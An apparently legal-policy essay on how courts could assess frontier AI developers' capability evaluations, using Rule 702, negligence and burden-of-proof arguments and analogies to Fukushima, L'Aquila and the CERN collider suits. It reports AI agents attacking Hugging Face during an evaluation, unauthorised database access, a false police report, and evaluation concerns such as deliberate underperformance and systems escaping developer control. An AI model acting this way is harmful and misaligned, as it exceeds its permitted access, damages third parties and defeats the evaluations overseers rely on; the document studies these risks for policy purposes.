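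The guidance is voluntary. Its authors wrote it for outside evaluators who run existing automated tests, and it leaves out:

- building a new test;
- judging AI agents, which use tools over many steps;
- attempts to break through safeguards;
- trials of human uplift;
- interpreting the results.

Many of the disputes about Astra would concern these gaps, because OpenAI relied on tests of agents and had to interpret mixed evidence. The Network will work on agents next, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), a post by the British government's AI Security Institute.

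Standards for safeguards are even less developed. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* opens by observing that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work. This matters whenever a developer releases a model despite finding a dangerous capability.

Any standard would also need frequent revision. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a May 2026 finding that the length of cyber tasks models can complete unaided doubles every few months. A fixed set of tasks can soon become too easy to distinguish between models, as happened when Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench.

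### What the field accepts

Developers and governments agree on much of how to run a test. According to the Frontier Model Forum, its members keep versions of a model that refuse less often, use realistic tools, compare results with those of human experts or earlier models, and check whether a low score reflects a refusal or deliberate underperformance. They also leave a margin for techniques that users may discover later.

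The government network had published a similar but more general list in February 2026. It appears in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* and covers clear objectives, repeatable methods, quality checks and estimates of uncertainty. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the result a "preliminary consensus" and notes that industry representatives attended the discussions.

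These are mainly the practices of the leading companies. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The institute campaigns for stronger AI safeguards, and its index covers much more than testing, but the grades make it hard to claim that every developer of advanced models follows the Forum's practices.

People in the field disagree much more about what the results mean. Barnett and Thiergart argue that evaluations cannot show the upper limit of a model's abilities, because testers have no principled way to know whether they have elicited all of them. The Forum thinks that a model's failure at a necessary step can establish that the risk is low enough.

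For misuse, both positions judge an evaluation by comparing testers with attackers. Barnett and Thiergart accept that an evaluation could in principle assess the risk if the testers were better than the attackers at finding dangerous uses. The Forum bases the amount of elicitation on what realistic attackers could achieve. They disagree in practice about whether testers are good enough. A developer with an unrestricted model and expert staff can probably outdo an amateur, but it will struggle to show that it can outdo an intelligence agency. An opinion that names the type of attacker and the period it covers would be much easier to defend than a general statement that the model is safe.

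Vaccaro and colleagues think developers rely too much on fixed benchmarks. The government network has not settled whether every evaluation needs a theory of how the ability being tested could lead to harm, how much detail evaluators should publish, or how to test a whole product instead of the model inside it. There is also little agreement on where a threshold should lie, as OpenAI found when it tried to set one for biology.

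A judge in New York, where the *Frye* test still applies, could reasonably find that the field accepts testing a model with its refusals removed. The judge could not find that the field generally accepts concluding, from a model's failure on a developer's tests, that attackers will not succeed. A federal judge could exclude that conclusion under Rule 702(d) while letting the jury hear the test results.

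### The five factors

| Factor | Present state | What would improve it |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Others can repeat many of the tests, but there is little evidence that scores predict real harm. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, forecasters greatly overestimated how much AI would help novices. | Occasional large uplift trials that show which quick tests are informative; a public statement beforehand of what result would change the conclusion |
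| Peer review | Developers publish their own reports, and those from spring 2025 left out details that a reviewer would need. | Reports that meet STREAM; independent reviewers with access to the sensitive details |
| Error rate | Developers can calculate the statistical uncertainty of a test, but not how often their below-threshold findings are wrong. Several published negative findings rest on too few trials. | Enough varied trials for a stated threshold; upper limits in every report; checks of old findings against later discoveries |
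| Controlling standards | Voluntary guidance covers automated tests but not agents, uplift trials, safeguards or interpretation. | Guidance on those subjects, with regular revision |
| General acceptance | Leading developers share basic testing practices but disagree with critics about what a negative result proves. | Conclusions limited to named attackers, methods and periods |

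## Should a rule about evidence become a rule about conduct?

Courts could make their test for expert evidence the standard of care. Under a rule that borrowed the wording of Rule 702, a developer would breach its duty if its risk assessment did not reliably apply reliable methods to sufficient data. Releasing a model with no assessment would also have to be a breach, because otherwise the rule would give developers a reason to skip the assessment.

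Using the Daubert test for expert evidence as a standard of care has several attractions. Judges would look at how the developer reached its forecast, so a company that tested well but was unlucky would not be liable, while one that counted a model's refusals as failed attacks could be. Courts have used the test for more than thirty years, though not always well. Judges would also ask for error rates, which could push developers to find out how often they wrongly conclude that a model is below a risk threshold.

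Raul and Dwyer (2003), in *Regulatory Daubert*, made a similar proposal for government agencies. They wanted judges to examine an agency's methods as closely as an expert witness's, without substituting their own policy preferences for the agency's. The agency would have to disclose its default assumptions, policy choices and factual uncertainties. Their main target was the Environmental Protection Agency, which they accused of passing off policy choices as science. They argued that the public is as entitled to sound science as private litigants are. By 2003 two courts had rejected the idea and none had adopted it. The Oklahoma Bar Association describes it as the minority view.

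### Deciding without a reliable method

A judge who thinks no expert has a reliable method can exclude them all, and the party with the burden of proof then loses. But a developer with a finished model has to release, restrict or withhold it, and can't make any of those choices without some view of the danger.

Bernstein, the critic of Berger and Twerski's proposal, opposes applying the test to agencies for a similar reason. *What To Do About Federal Agency Science* (Bernstein 2015) argues that courts must exclude speculation about past events, while regulators often have to speculate about future risks. *Importing Daubert to Administrative Agencies Through the Information Quality Act* (Wagner 2004) adds that judges screen evidence partly to avoid confusing jurors and wasting money on trials. Agencies have no jurors and employ hundreds of experts.

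A developer about to release a model is in much the same position as a regulator. If every release without a reliable forecast were a breach, nearly every recent frontier release would be one, and the rule would come close to strict liability. The rule would also be too lenient in one respect, because a developer could learn through reliable tests that its model can break into banks' computer systems, release it without safeguards, and still comply.

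However, Bernstein makes an exception that counts against developers. He thinks Rule 702 exists to counter the bias of experts whom the parties choose and pay, so he would apply it in agency hearings where opposing experts argue over what caused a person's injury. Schachtman Law's *Professor Bernstein's Critique of Regulatory Daubert* lists his three sources of bias: experts deliberately slant their testimony, they unconsciously favor whoever pays them, and lawyers can pick a convenient witness. It counters that scientists who advise regulators have careers and causes of their own. But an agency doesn't sell the chemicals it assesses, whereas a developer profits when its staff find a model safe, and it chooses most of the tests. That is a good reason to be strict about the developer's reassurances, but a much weaker reason to be strict about its staff's warnings.

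Suppose that after the 100 failed trials an engineer tries an improvised tool, gets into the test network once and can't repeat the success. The result has no error rate and no peer review. Under a strict reading of the rule, the developer could leave it out of the assessment as unreliable, but a prudent developer would delay the release and find out what had happened.

American agencies have faced demands to discard warnings in this way. The Information Quality Act lets people petition an agency to correct unreliable information. Wagner found that the main petitions closely resembled motions to exclude experts. One challenged EPA brochures that warned car mechanics about asbestos in brake linings, and another asked several agencies to remove climate models from their websites. The agencies refused the climate petition, and the EPA was receiving only about one petition a month, so the early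 effect was probably small. Still, the petitioners had found a way to present a disagreement about policy as a complaint about method.

### The same hundred failures, with the burden reversed

The burden of proof matters because weak evidence proves neither danger nor safety. This is largely why two American cases about toxic substances had different outcomes.

The EPA had limited lead in petrol under a statute that allowed it to act if emissions "will endanger" public health. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the limits in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976). It accepted many "inconclusive but suggestive" studies that pointed the same way, rather than looking for one conclusive study. The court declined to "demand rigorous step-by-step proof of cause and effect" (quoted in Environmental Law Reporter, 2011).

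Robert Joiner, the electrician with lung cancer, also argued that the studies he cited showed a link when taken together. The Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2011) notes that Justice Stevens would have let a trial judge admit such an argument, partly because risk assessors often reason that way. The majority upheld the trial judge's decision to exclude it. An agency may therefore act on a pattern of evidence that an injured person can't put before a jury.

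In the 1980 benzene case, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down an Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) rule that would have cut the limit on workers' exposure to benzene from 10 parts per million to 1. OSHA had said that even a rough estimate of the danger at low levels was impossible, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Assessing Regulatory Costs and Benefits* (2011). OSHA's policy for carcinogens required industry to prove that some level of exposure was safe. Justice Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that OSHA had to show that exposure at 10 parts per million more likely than not posed a significant risk, but that it did not have to wait for deaths. Legal Planet's *Climate Change Versus the Benzene Case* (2009) objects that hardly anything in the statute supported a demand for numbers, and that such demands leave agencies to choose between doing nothing and feigning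 certainty.

The network example shows how much the result can depend on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose everyone agrees that the model is too dangerous to release if it succeeds in more than 1% of attempts, and that whoever bears the burden must meet the conventional 5% significance level. A model with a true success rate of exactly 1% would have about an 8% chance of succeeding at least three times in 100 trials, and about a 2% chance of succeeding at least four times. Proving the model dangerous therefore takes at least four successes in 100 trials.

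| Test result | What it proves | If challengers must prove danger | If the developer must prove safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 successes in 100 trials | Neither | Release | No release |
| 4 or more in 100 | Danger | No release | No release |
| 0 in 300 | Safety | Release | Release |
| 1 to 6 in 300 | Neither | Release | No release |
| 7 or more in 300 | Danger | No release | No release |

No possible result of 100 trials proves that the model is safe. If challengers have the burden of proof, a developer can benefit from running a small test, because a small test rarely proves anything. If the developer has the burden, it needs at least 300 trials. Civil courts ask only what is more likely than not, so they might accept less evidence than this table suggests. But a judge could exclude an expert who calls the model "probably safe" or "probably dangerous" without a sound basis.

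Under Rule 702, whoever offers an expert's opinion must show that it is reliable, but in a negligence suit for damages, the plaintiff must prove the breach. If courts used the same reliability test to judge a developer's conduct without shifting the burden of proof, the plaintiff would have to prove that the developer's methods were unreliable, mostly from records that the developer holds. A court could ease that burden by requiring the developer to explain its methods first.

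*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) suggests a bolder change. A plaintiff could reach a jury without further evidence of carelessness when a model does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safe performance. That might help a company like Hugging Face, which AI agents attacked during an evaluation. It would help the bank less, because the bank's attacker was a person using the model as a tool.

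### What Rule 702 already does in a negligence trial

Judges will apply Rule 702 in negligence suits over AI even if nobody turns it into a standard of care. Corporate Compliance Insights expects courts to piece together a definition of reasonable care from industry practice, internal policies, voluntary frameworks and expert testimony. Judges will therefore have to screen the experts who testify about what a prudent developer would have done. If the victims' expert says a prudent developer would have run 3,000 trials, the judge should ask where that number comes from. The expert might have calculated it from a stated success rate and know how competent evaluators work. But if it reflects only a feeling that more testing is better, the jury should not hear it.

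The judge also has to screen the developer's assessment when an expert relies on it to prove something about the model. Suppose the company's expert says the model could not have carried out the attack because it failed in 100 trials. Those trials must be good enough to support that conclusion, and they probably aren't if the staff recorded refusals as failures. Judges have mostly used the rule to exclude plaintiffs' experts, but Hackney, discussing climate lawsuits in *Flipping Daubert*, argues that plaintiffs could in principle use it against a defendant's experts.

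A ruling on that point would not decide whether the developer was careful. The jury could still see the assessment as evidence of what the developer knew and did. It might find that the developer took reasonable care because no better method existed, even though the assessment was too weak to prove the model harmless. It might also find that the developer carelessly ignored a reliable result.

### Stating and justifying the assumptions

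A more workable rule would still focus on method but would not require every method to be reliable. The developer would have to state the assumptions behind its conclusion, justify each one and report the remaining uncertainty. If it could not support a claim, it would have to act more cautiously.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, set out the fullest version, as a proposal for regulation rather than negligence law. Developers would defend their assumptions as part of their case for safety, and outsiders would review the justifications. When a developer says that a model lacks a dangerous ability, it typically assumes that:

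- it has thought of all the important ways the model could cause serious harm;
- a model that fails the test tasks would also fail at the real thing;
- the testers have brought out everything relevant that the model can do.

Forecasts about models that nobody has built yet need additional assumptions.

In the network case, the developer would have had to state in writing that its test network was at least as easy to break into as a bank's, and that no attacker would get around the refusals. An evaluator would have been very unlikely to sign the statement about refusals. Writing these claims down would have exposed the mistake before release, without any statistics.

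US advertising law already contains a conduct rule of this kind. In a policy statement, the FTC (1984), the federal consumer-protection agency, confirmed that advertisers need a "reasonable basis" for an objective claim before they make it. How much evidence they need depends on factors including the consequences if the claim is false, the cost of getting the evidence and the amount experts consider reasonable. An advertiser who makes a claim without a reasonable basis breaks the law even if later research shows the claim was true.

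The advertiser can comply by dropping the claim. A developer can sometimes do something similar. If it can't show that its model is incapable of an attack, it can offer the model only to vetted organisations, so that its case for safety depends less on what the model can't do.

Barnett and Thiergart want a stricter consequence, which is to halt development if the tests showed unacceptable danger or if the developer could not adequately justify its assumptions. Since they also think many of those assumptions can't be justified well at present, their rule would probably stop much of today's frontier development. A legislature could choose that rule, but a court applying Judge Hand's formula would have to weigh the burden of a halt, and would more naturally expect precautions in proportion to the uncertainty about the danger. A developer with 100 clean trials would take precautions as if its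 model might succeed 3% of the time, and a developer with 3,000 would assume 0.1%. Companies would then have a reason to test more, because more testing could justify lighter safeguards.

Cautious estimates can also compound to overstate a risk. If an assessor doubles each of four estimates to be safe and then multiplies them, the final risk estimate is sixteen times as high. Raul and Dwyer made a similar complaint about the EPA, and cited government auditors who wanted the agency to disclose its cautious assumptions and show how they changed the result. OpenAI did this for its biology test by reporting the actual score alongside its cautious upper figure.

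Evidence can't justify every step of a risk assessment. *The "Bad Science" Fiction* (Wagner, 2003) describes regulation as alternating between science and policy, beginning with the question of how much risk to tolerate. An example is whether to accept a one-in-500 chance of a $10 billion attack. The developer should say how much risk it chose to accept and why, but its evaluators have no special authority over that choice.

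The obvious objection is cost. Frontier developers can easily afford to write down their assumptions, but the long trials needed to support some of them are harder to afford. The FTC's approach would help because it takes the cost of evidence into account but requires more evidence when a mistake would be serious.

Honesty could also hurt a developer in court. An admission such as "We could not justify this assumption" would look terrible to a jury. Courts would need to count such an admission in the developer's favour if it took matching precautions. Otherwise, its lawyers would keep such admissions out of its risk assessments.

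Confidentiality is easier to deal with. Barnett and Thiergart accept that developers should not publish dangerous details. The FTC usually asks companies for their evidence privately, and judges can let only the lawyers and experts in a case see sensitive documents. Ramakrishnan wants government bodies or credibly neutral outsiders to check that developers investigate risks properly before anyone is hurt. Neutral outsiders may be difficult to find, because firms with the right skills, such as Irregular, already test models for the developers.

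## What have courts done when the forecasting method itself was disputed?

Much of the litigation over the Fukushima nuclear disaster has concerned whether a single tsunami forecast was good enough to act on, and Japanese judges have disagreed about this for years. In 2008 Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) received an estimate that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could hit its Fukushima Daiichi plant, where the main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea. The company asked for more research and built no new defences. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami flooded the plant, and three reactors melted down.

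### A disputed assumption and a standard calculation

The estimate had two parts. The first was an assessment that the government's Earthquake Research Committee published in July 2002. The committee counted three large tsunami-generating earthquakes in about 400 years along the Japan Trench, off the country's north-east coast. That is one every 133 years on average, so if such earthquakes strike at random, the probability of another within 30 years is 1 − e^(−30/133), or about 20%. The committee thought the next one could happen anywhere along the trench. For any particular stretch, the probability was about 6%.

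The stretch off Fukushima had no record of such an earthquake, and some seismologists doubted that the three earlier ones were of the same type. In 2003 the committee graded its confidence in the location and the probability as C on a scale from A to D.

The second part was less controversial. According to the Supreme Court of Japan's *Case seeking restoration, etc* (2022), one of the rulings on the disaster, TEPCO had an affiliated company model the 1896 earthquake, the most recent of the three, as if it had happened off Fukushima. The affiliate used the civil engineers' standard method to run many simulations with varied assumptions. The highest simulated wave reached 15.707 metres at the south-east front of the site and left up to 2.6 metres of water near the main buildings. TEPCO looked into defences, then stopped and asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study the 2002 assessment.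 It gave the nuclear regulator the 15.7-metre figure on 7 March 2011, four days before the disaster.

### Six rulings on Fukushima

| Court | Defendants | View of the forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sendai High Court, 2020 | The state | It made a tsunami above the level of the site foreseeable by the end of 2002 | State liable |
| Supreme Court, June 2022 | The state | Left the reliability of the 2002 assessment undecided | State not liable, because a seawall based on the forecast would probably have failed |
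| Tokyo District Court, July 2022 | Five TEPCO executives | Credible enough to require action | Four owed the company 13.3 trillion yen |
| Supreme Court, March 2025 | Two TEPCO executives, on criminal charges | Not reliable enough to make the tsunami foreseeable | Acquitted |
| Tokyo High Court, June 2025 | The TEPCO executives | Deserved respect, but did not justify urgent construction | No damages |
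| Osaka District Court, September 2026 | The state and TEPCO | Regulation would hardly have prevented the accident | State not liable; TEPCO to pay some plaintiffs |

In a suit that shareholders brought on TEPCO's behalf, the Tokyo District Court found the government's assessment "scientifically credible", according to JURIST's *Japan high court overturns Fukushima disaster compensation ruling*. The judges gave weight to the assessment because it came from an official committee of leading specialists. They accepted that the executives could ask engineers for more research, but not that they could leave the plant unprotected in the meantime. The company could have made the buildings and important rooms watertight.

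The Tokyo High Court reversed this ruling. According to Nuclear Engineering International, Judge Toshikazu Kino said TEPCO should have respected the assessment, but that it was not a sufficient basis for rapid construction work and the tsunami was not foreseeable. The shareholders' lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, called this "logically contradictory" and planned to appeal to the Supreme Court. The judge's statements can both be true, since a forecast can be good enough to justify further study but too weak to justify an expensive wall. But that doesn't explain why the company could postpone cheaper precautions while it waited for the study.

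After public prosecutors declined to bring charges, a citizens' panel brought the criminal case, which blamed the executives for the deaths of 44 elderly patients during or after evacuation. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals of Sakae Muto and Ichiro Takekuro because, Newsday reports, it did not consider the 2002 projection reliable enough to predict a tsunami of that size. By then the dispute had narrowed to whether the executives should have shut down the reactors. A court will want stronger evidence to fault executives for not shutting down reactors than for not installing waterproof doors, and even stronger evidence before it sends anyone to prison.

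The 2022 Supreme Court ruling concerned a minister's failure to order TEPCO to protect the plant. The majority found that if he had given the order, TEPCO would probably have built a seawall for the predicted tsunami, mainly to keep water out on the south-east side. The real earthquake had a tsunami magnitude of 9.1, compared with the predicted 8.2. Water also came in from the east and stood up to 5.5 metres deep near the main buildings. The majority concluded that the wall would probably not have stopped the flooding, so the claim failed on causation. The Sendai court had presumed causation because the state had not shown that the proposed measures would have been useless, but the Supreme Court rejected that presumption.

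Justice Hiroyuki Kanno thought both TEPCO and the state had been "excessively slow" to check the assessment, but he agreed with the majority because hardly anyone had discussed waterproofing as a main defence before 2011. He compared the case to a medical accident that a hospital could have prevented with equipment no other hospital had yet installed. His reasoning is close to a customary care standard. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a judge could have asked whether the whole nuclear industry was too slow to waterproof its plants.

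Justice Koichi Kusano considered a different test of causation. He thought it might be fair to hold the state liable if the predicted tsunami would have caused a similar accident, even though the real tsunami was bigger. After examining the reactors one by one, he concluded that they might well have survived the predicted tsunami, because it would probably have left them with power from outside the plant.

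Kusano's test could matter for AI. Suppose a developer ignores evidence that its model can break into small banks, and someone then uses the model against a stock exchange. Under the majority's reasoning, the developer escapes liability if safeguards designed for the smaller attack would not have stopped the larger one. A court using Kusano's test would also ask whether attacks on small banks would have done similar damage.

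Lower courts have followed the 2022 ruling on the state's liability. *日本一法院判决东电赔偿福岛核事故避难者* (张, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, describes the Osaka decision of 2 September 2026. The court ordered TEPCO to pay about 90 million yen to some of the 221 plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had asked for 2.9 billion yen and said they would appeal. Residents don't have to prove that TEPCO should have trusted the forecast, because Japanese law makes nuclear operators strictly liable for nuclear damage.

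The courts that ruled on the forecast mostly asked whether it was reliable enough to create a duty. Under Judge Hand's formula, they would have asked how much protection a doubtful forecast justifies. If the executives had given the committee's 6% forecast only a one-in-ten chance of being right, the probability would have been 0.6%, and 0.6% of the 13.3 trillion yen in damages is about 80 billion yen. That would pay for a great deal of waterproofing, though perhaps not for a long shutdown. The figure favors the shareholders, since nobody knew the size of the loss in 2008 and Kusano doubted that the predicted tsunami would have caused a meltdown. Even so, the District Court's position on interim precautions seems better than the High Court's.

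### Experts and a reassuring official in L'Aquila

Italian prosecutors charged the people who had assessed the earthquake risk in L'Aquila, where an earthquake killed 309 people on 6 April 2009. Small tremors had shaken the city for months, and a local technician had alarmed residents with earthquake predictions based on radon gas. On 31 March, the national Civil Protection Department brought members of the government's Major Risks Commission to the city for a meeting of about an hour. According to the minutes, the seismologist Enzo Boschi considered a large earthquake unlikely in the short term but said nobody could rule it out.

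Before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the department's deputy head, had said in a television interview that scientists had told him there was no danger, because the tremors were steadily releasing energy. He agreed when the interviewer suggested that people should have a glass of wine. Seismologists do not take small tremors as a sign that no large one will follow. Some residents traditionally spent the night outdoors after a strong tremor, and relatives testified that victims had stayed inside because of the official reassurance.

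In October 2012 Judge Marco Billi convicted De Bernardinis and six scientific experts of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. Many scientists protested that nobody can predict an earthquake, and Billi agreed. In his written reasons, he blamed the defendants for a superficial and generic risk assessment that neglected matters such as the weakness of the city's old buildings. He thought the law that gave the Commission its task required a proper analysis.

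An appeals court acquitted the six experts in November 2014. It judged them by whether they had followed the scientific knowledge of the time, not by a general legal duty to analyse the risk fully, and found that they had. It also found that they were not responsible for the reassurance. De Bernardinis had spoken before hearing them, and his claim about the release of energy had no scientific basis. The court upheld his conviction for some of the deaths but reduced his sentence to a suspended two-year term. Italy's highest court confirmed the outcome in November 2015.

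The two courts applied different standards of care to the experts. Billi's standard was closer to reasonable care, since he asked what a useful assessment should have included. The appeals court mostly asked whether the experts' statements matched accepted science, which is more like customary care. That standard is easier to satisfy, because an expert can make only true statements about earthquakes and still leave out what residents need to know.

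An international commission led by the seismologist Thomas Jordan later found that the methods of the time could sometimes show a 100-fold to 1,000-fold rise in the short-term probability of a large earthquake. The probability on any given day still rarely exceeded 1%. Such forecasts therefore supported neither a statement that there was "no danger" nor a call to evacuate.

For an AI developer, the official's conviction is probably the more useful warning. Its evaluators may correctly report that a model failed all 100 attempts and that this doesn't rule out a 3% success rate. If an executive then announces that the model cannot hack a bank, the evaluators' caution won't protect the executive, and a bank may have relied on the announcement. But the appeals court's reasoning is lenient towards experts who let someone else turn their doubts into a reassurance. Before the L'Aquila meeting, the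 head of the department had described it in a recorded telephone call as a media operation.

### The collider suits

The courts in Japan and Italy already knew what had happened when they ruled. Judges asked to stop an experiment because it might destroy the world have mostly found a reason not to examine the forecast.

In September 2008, the European physics laboratory CERN first switched on the Large Hadron Collider, a machine near Geneva that smashes subatomic particles together. Critics feared that a collision might make a microscopic black hole that would slowly swallow the Earth. CERN's main answer was that cosmic rays have produced similar or more energetic collisions throughout the universe for billions of years without destroying the planets and stars they hit.

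In March 2008 Walter L. Wagner and Luis Sancho asked a federal court in Hawaii to halt the collider project until the US government had completed an environmental review. The judge dismissed the suit because the United States had paid less than a tenth of the cost and did not control the collider. In 2010 an appeals court agreed that the case could not go ahead, but for a different reason. It held that Wagner lacked standing, the personal stake a plaintiff needs to sue, because a speculative fear of future harm isn't enough.

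European courts also declined to intervene. The European Court of Human Rights refused an emergency order in August 2008. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court rejected a similar complaint in 2010, but it explained what a plaintiff would have to show. She had to engage with the scientists' arguments at a suitable technical level, because a general distrust of physics was not enough. She also had to explain how the feared harm could happen, however enormous it was.

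### Johnson's way of judging the assessors

Eric Johnson, an American law professor, asked in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) what a judge should do if such a suit ever reached the merits, and he thought the usual legal methods would fail.

Screening expert witnesses works badly when almost everyone with the right knowledge belongs to the field that wants the experiment. General acceptance then measures the opinion of people with an interest in the result, and critics from outside the field may be excluded because they lack the qualifications. As with Hansen's ice sheets, the forecast has no error rate, so a judge who can't follow the mathematics chooses between experts by reputation.

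Cost-benefit analysis has a different problem. If the loss of the Earth counts as infinite, any probability above zero outweighs every possible benefit, and a plaintiff could stop any experiment by describing a way it might destroy the Earth. If the loss counts as finite, the answer depends on a probability that nobody can defend. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing seven billion people amounts to seven expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 7,000.

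Johnson's alternative is to examine the people who made the assessment and how they made it. A judge can do this without settling the physics:

- **Theory.** How settled is the science behind the reassurance? Could a new discovery overturn it?
- **Work.** Did the assessors make careless mistakes, leave steps unchecked or use a weak method?
- **Incentives.** What would the assessors and their employer have lost if they had found a danger?
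- **Culture.** Could members of the organisation raise doubts, and did anyone take them seriously?

The history of CERN's collider shows why he asks about theory. In 1999, physicists who reviewed an earlier American machine said its energies were far too low to make a black hole. Two years later, other physicists calculated that if space has extra dimensions, CERN's collider might make about one a second. CERN's reviewers replied in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once, through a process nobody has observed. After some physicists questioned whether they would evaporate, a 2008 study argued that even lasting black holes would be harmless, because cosmic rays would otherwise have destroyed certain very dense stars.

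Johnson reads this history as a warning that the next argument could fail too. A physicist might answer that each argument was stronger than the one before, and that scientists should revise their reasons. The collider has since run for years without a disaster, as CERN predicted, which is good evidence against a large risk but little evidence against a very small one.

His method would be easier to apply to an AI developer. A judge could see, without understanding how the model works, that the staff counted refusals as failed attacks, that finding a danger would have cost the company months of revenue, and that a manager had ignored an engineer's request for 1,000 trials. The developer's internal messages would matter at least as much as its benchmark scores.

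One weakness of Johnson's method is that a company with selfish motives and a bad culture can still be right about its model. Almost every expert in a small field also has some stake in it. A judge could easily end up speculating about people's motives instead of addressing a difficult technical question. Johnson's questions help a court decide how far to trust an assessment, but not how dangerous the model is.

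### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg gave this problem a mathematical form in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). They pointed out that an assessment gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. If X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

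P(X|A) is the probability of disaster if the argument is sound, and P(X|not A) is the probability if it isn't. When an assessment puts the risk at one in a billion, the second half of the formula can easily be larger, because few scientific arguments have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of containing a serious mistake. Ord and his co-authors used the rate at which journals retract papers as a minimum estimate of how often such mistakes occur. They also cited a 1954 American nuclear test in which the bomb was about two and a half times as powerful as expected, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium would hardly react.

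Suppose a developer concludes that the chance of the $10 billion network attack is one in 100,000. There is a 10% chance that its argument is unsound, perhaps because the testers missed an obvious technique, and in that case the chance of an attack is 5%. Then:

P(X) = 0.00001 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005009

The chance of an attack is about one in 200, which is 500 times the developer's figure.

| Situation | Chance of an attack | Expected loss |
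|---|---|---|
| Developer's own figure | 0.001% | $100,000 |
| Allowing for a 10% chance of an unsound argument | 0.501% | $50.1 million |
| The same, but with the developer's own figure 100 times lower | 0.500% | $50.0 million |
| The same as the second row, but after a review that halves the chance of an unsound argument | 0.251% | $25.1 million |

Under Hand's formula, a $20 million review would be worth paying for, while further work on the developer's own figure would be nearly worthless. The best reviewers would be outsiders, because two arguments from the same team often share a mistake. If two arguments each have a 10% chance of being unsound and their flaws are independent, the chance that both are unsound is only 1%.

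P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the safety argument is wrong, is the hardest number to defend. A mistake in CERN's safety argument would not mean that the collider was likely to destroy the Earth. If the chance of a mistake is one in 1,000 and the chance of disaster given a mistake is one in a million, the second half of the formula comes to only one in a billion. A plaintiff's expert could get almost any answer by raising P(X|not A), but would have to justify the value under Rule 702. That is easier for cyberattacks, since AI agents have already broken into other companies' systems.

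### When judges defer

The U.S. Supreme Court was much more trusting of scientific forecasts in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. NRDC* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission was licensing reactors even though the country had no permanent store for their waste. It told its licensing boards to assume that the waste would release no radiation into the environment once it was sealed underground. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, objected that this ignored real uncertainty, and an appeals court agreed.

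The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the assumption. The justices thought a court should be "at its most deferential" when an agency makes predictions "at the frontiers of science", as the Commission had. They also upheld it because the Commission had discussed the uncertainties openly, used the assumption for a limited purpose and balanced it with the cautious assumption that certain radioactive gases would all escape before anyone sealed the store. The United States still has no permanent store for this waste, so nobody has tested the prediction.

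AI developers also make predictions at the frontiers of science, but they have a weak claim to the same deference. Congress had given the Commission the job of judging nuclear safety, and the Commission had reached its view in public, after hearing objections. A developer has no such mandate and keeps most of its evidence private. Johnson argued in a later article that courts should defer less even to government agencies when those agencies assess the risks of their own experiments, and his criticism applies more strongly to a company. A judge could reasonably give more weight to an assessment by a government body that had run its own tests on the model.

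### The November 2026 suit

On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco Superior Court. The plaintiffs are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) reports that they want one order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best on the day of the complaint, and another barring them from using AI to autonomously conduct or direct research on more capable systems.

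The groups rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful and unfair business practices. They say the companies are creating a public nuisance that harms public health and people's use of their property, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the groups call unlawful in their complaint, including letting AI systems improve themselves and deploying systems that hack other people's computers or can escape their developers' control.

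This legal basis avoids some of the problems that defeated the collider suits. The plaintiffs don't have to prove negligence, so they don't need to show which step of a risk assessment was careless. They must have lost money or property, and *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (ABC News, 2026) reports that the groups say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat. In 2023, California's highest court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association that had spent staff time responding to an insurer's policy. The plaintiffs may therefore get further than Walter Wagner did in federal court.

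The plaintiffs can also point to harm that has already happened. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which it says OpenAI did not discover until days later. It also describes unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. These incidents are much better evidence than anyone had about the collider, but they are far less severe than human extinction, so the plaintiffs will need a forecast to connect the two.

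The plaintiffs rely heavily on the defendants' own statements about the dangers of AI. The complaint quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25%. It quotes Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, as saying in 2015 that AI would probably lead to the end of the world. It also cites Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing, in which the company warned that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

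Courts generally let a party use its opponent's own statements as evidence, even if those statements would not meet the test for expert testimony. The statements make it hard for the companies to call the danger absurd, but they are much weaker as forecasts. Nobody has shown a method behind the 25% figure, and it covers the whole future of AI, not the next model from a particular company.

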